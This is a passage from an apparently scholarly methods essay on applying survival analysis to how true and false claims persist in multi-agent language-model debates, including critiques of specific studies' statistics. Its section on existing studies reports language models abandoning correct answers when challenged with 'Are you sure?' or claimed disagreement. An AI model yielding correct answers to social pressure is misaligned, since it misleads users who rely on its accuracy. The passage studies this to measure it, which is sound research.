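Analysts sometimes treat every kind of loss except the one they are studying as censoring. In this example, that would give estimated three-round survival rates of 86% for true claims and 51% for false ones. These estimates apply to a hypothetical debate in which agents never silently drop claims. In the actual debate, 34% of true claims and 34% of false claims survive.

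A multinomial model estimates all the hazards together. Its probability of a loss of kind k in a given round is

exp(ηₖ) / (1 + exp(η₁) + exp(η₂) + …),

where each η is a separate sum of effects, like the right-hand side of the logistic model. Truth can then have one coefficient for refutation and another for silent dropping. *mCube* (2022) takes this kind of approach to insurance claims, with one row for each period a claim spends in a given state and several ways to leave it.

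A merged claim may also survive only in part. If "the Earth is 147 million kilometres from the Sun in early January" becomes "the Earth is closer to the Sun in January", the conclusion remains but the distance is gone. Experimenters could run the analysis twice, counting merged claims first as lost and then as surviving, to see whether the answer changes. Claims may also disappear for a round and come back, so experimenters need to decide in advance how many rounds a claim must be absent before it counts as lost.

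### Claims that share a fate

Claims from the same debate are not independent. If agents change their answer, they may abandon ten supporting claims at once, and counting these as ten separate losses would exaggerate the evidence. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, retracting a claim automatically affects every claim that depends on it.

Suppose ten debates produce 20 claims each, and the outcomes of claims in the same debate have a correlation of 0.2. A standard formula divides the total by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2, or 4.8, so the 200 claims provide about as much information as 42 independent ones. Collecting more claims from each debate therefore helps much less than running more debates. To account for this kind of correlation, Lai estimated uncertainty by resampling whole debate topics instead of individual turns.

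### Matching errors and missing replies

When software misses a restatement, a surviving claim looks lost. If it misses 10% of restatements in each round, 27% of claims that last three rounds will seem to have disappeared. The errors are worse if their rate depends on whether a claim is true. Suppose agents reword true claims more because they contain more detail, so the software misses 10% of restatements of true claims but only 5% of restatements of false ones. Even if no claim disappeared, the estimated survival rates after three rounds would be 73% for true claims and 86% for false ones.

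Automatic matching may not be accurate enough for this purpose. Lai's similarity scores agreed only weakly with human judgements of individual pairs, although pairs with very high scores were more likely to be real repetitions. Wan and colleagues' method gave average scores between 0.935 and 0.993 for critical facts in agents' opening posts, which were supposed to mention every assigned fact. The shortfall could come from agents omitting facts or from GPT-5 failing to spot them. People should check a sample of matches and calculate error rates separately for true and false claims.

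Some replies may also contain no usable verdict. In Shu's experiment on judging programs, a program dropped out as soon as any model gave such a reply. Of the programs that dropped out in the first round of debate, 31.1% had begun with a 4–3 split, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. Comparing all the programs before debate with only the remaining ones afterwards would have overstated the rise in unanimity by about 13 percentage points.

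Shu therefore compared the same 291 programs in every round. This made the comparison fair but left out many of the hardest cases. Before debate, 39.5% of panels were unanimous on the retained programs, compared with 25.0% on the full set. Most unreadable replies came from one model, and removing it from the panel gave similar results with fewer missing cases. A study of claims would have the same problem if agents gave unreadable replies more often when a claim was under attack.

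Experimenters can test how much missing data matters by assuming the worst. Suppose 60 of 100 claims survive, 25 disappear and 15 have unreadable outcomes. Ignoring the unreadable claims gives a survival rate of 71%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 75%. Wang and Yang did something similar because they had to leave out the 14–15% of questions on which no two agents agreed after debate. Under the worst assumptions, agents' reasoning still matched less well after debate than among agents that had never communicated. But those assumptions reversed the finding that debated answers contained fewer contradictions.

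### What existing studies have measured

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) used survival analysis to study how long language models keep answering correctly when challenged. Nine models answered questions from 39 subjects and then faced up to eight challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or a statement that most people disagreed. The event was the first wrong answer, and conversations in which the model answered correctly through all eight rounds were censored. The data covered 36,951 turns.

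The researchers compared Cox models with accelerated failure time (AFT) models, which assume that each factor stretches or shrinks the time until failure. They also tried a random survival forest, which combines many decision trees. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of conversations in which the model assigns the higher risk to the conversation that fails first, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, averaged here over the eight rounds, and lower scores are better. The table shows five of the nine statistical models.

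| Model | C-index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.861 | 0.344 |
| Cox, with effects that vary by language model | 0.868 | 0.343 |
| Weibull AFT | 0.874 | 0.180 |
| Weibull AFT, with effects that vary by language model | 0.869 | 0.175 |
| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.190 |

All the models ranked conversations well, but the Cox models gave poor probabilities. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, better than either Cox model. One reason may be that the proportional hazards assumption failed. The effect of an abrupt change in meaning from one challenge to the next varied over the conversation (p = 0.032), and there was stronger evidence that effects specific to each language model also varied (p = 0.003). The effect of truth on a claim's hazard could also change from round to round, which is a good reason to include a term for that change.

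The AFT models' advantage is probably exaggerated. All the models scored about 0.12 in the first round, but by the eighth the Cox models scored about 0.45 and one AFT model scored 0.000. A score of zero would mean that the model perfectly predicted which conversations survived, which is hard to reconcile with its C-index of 0.872. The scoring may have mishandled the censored conversations, which made up 52 of the 140 conversations used to test a warning system based on these models.

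Li, Krishnan and Padman also found that abrupt changes in the challenges made failure more likely, while a larger total amount of change seemed to protect the model. They take the agreement between the Cox and AFT results as evidence that this protection is real. But the AFT models used summaries of whole conversations. If these totals stopped at the first wrong answer, longer conversations would have larger totals because they had more rounds. Counting repetitions could create the same problem. A claim that an agent states once a round reaches eight repetitions only if it survives eight rounds, so repetition would appear to prolong survival in a model that used the final count, even if it had no effect.

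*Time-to-Inconsistency* kept only conversations that began with a right answer, so it cannot compare truth with falsehood. A study could test whether models keep right answers longer than wrong ones by adding conversations that began with a wrong answer and applying the same pressure to both.

Cheng, Quelle and Hale (2026), in *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media*, tracked the survival of claims themselves. They grouped 446,829 posts about COVID-19 conspiracy theories into claims by similarity of meaning, and treated a claim as dead after 30 days without a post. Claims whose wording drifted in the first 24 hours lasted 27% longer. This analysis included only claims that survived the first day, so a long life could not have caused the early drift. Claims that changed in other ways lasted two or three times as long. Those estimates may be inflated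 if the researchers counted changes over a claim's whole life, since longer-lived claims have more time to change. Every claim in the study was a conspiracy claim, so this study too has no true claims for comparison.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to include truth and all five of its rivals in one model of whether claims survive a debate. Li, Liu and Yuen used initial correctness, unanimity and agreement together to predict how debates would develop, with moderate success (AUROC 0.669), but their model leaves out fluency, speaking order and repetition. It also concerns whole answers rather than individual claims, as does the comparison by Hao and colleagues of right and wrong answers with similar initial support. Liu and colleagues came closest to the right design for testing style, because they rewrote the true side in some debates and the false side in others. However,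 their main model predicts a person's verdict from which side they rewrote, and has no term for truth.

Wan and colleagues' experiment would need the fewest changes because it already follows individual facts from round to round. The researchers would have to give agents a mix of equally detailed true and false facts, and have GPT-5 use the same standard to check whether each one was still present. They could then randomly vary how many agents received each fact and how confidently the agents' opening posts stated it.
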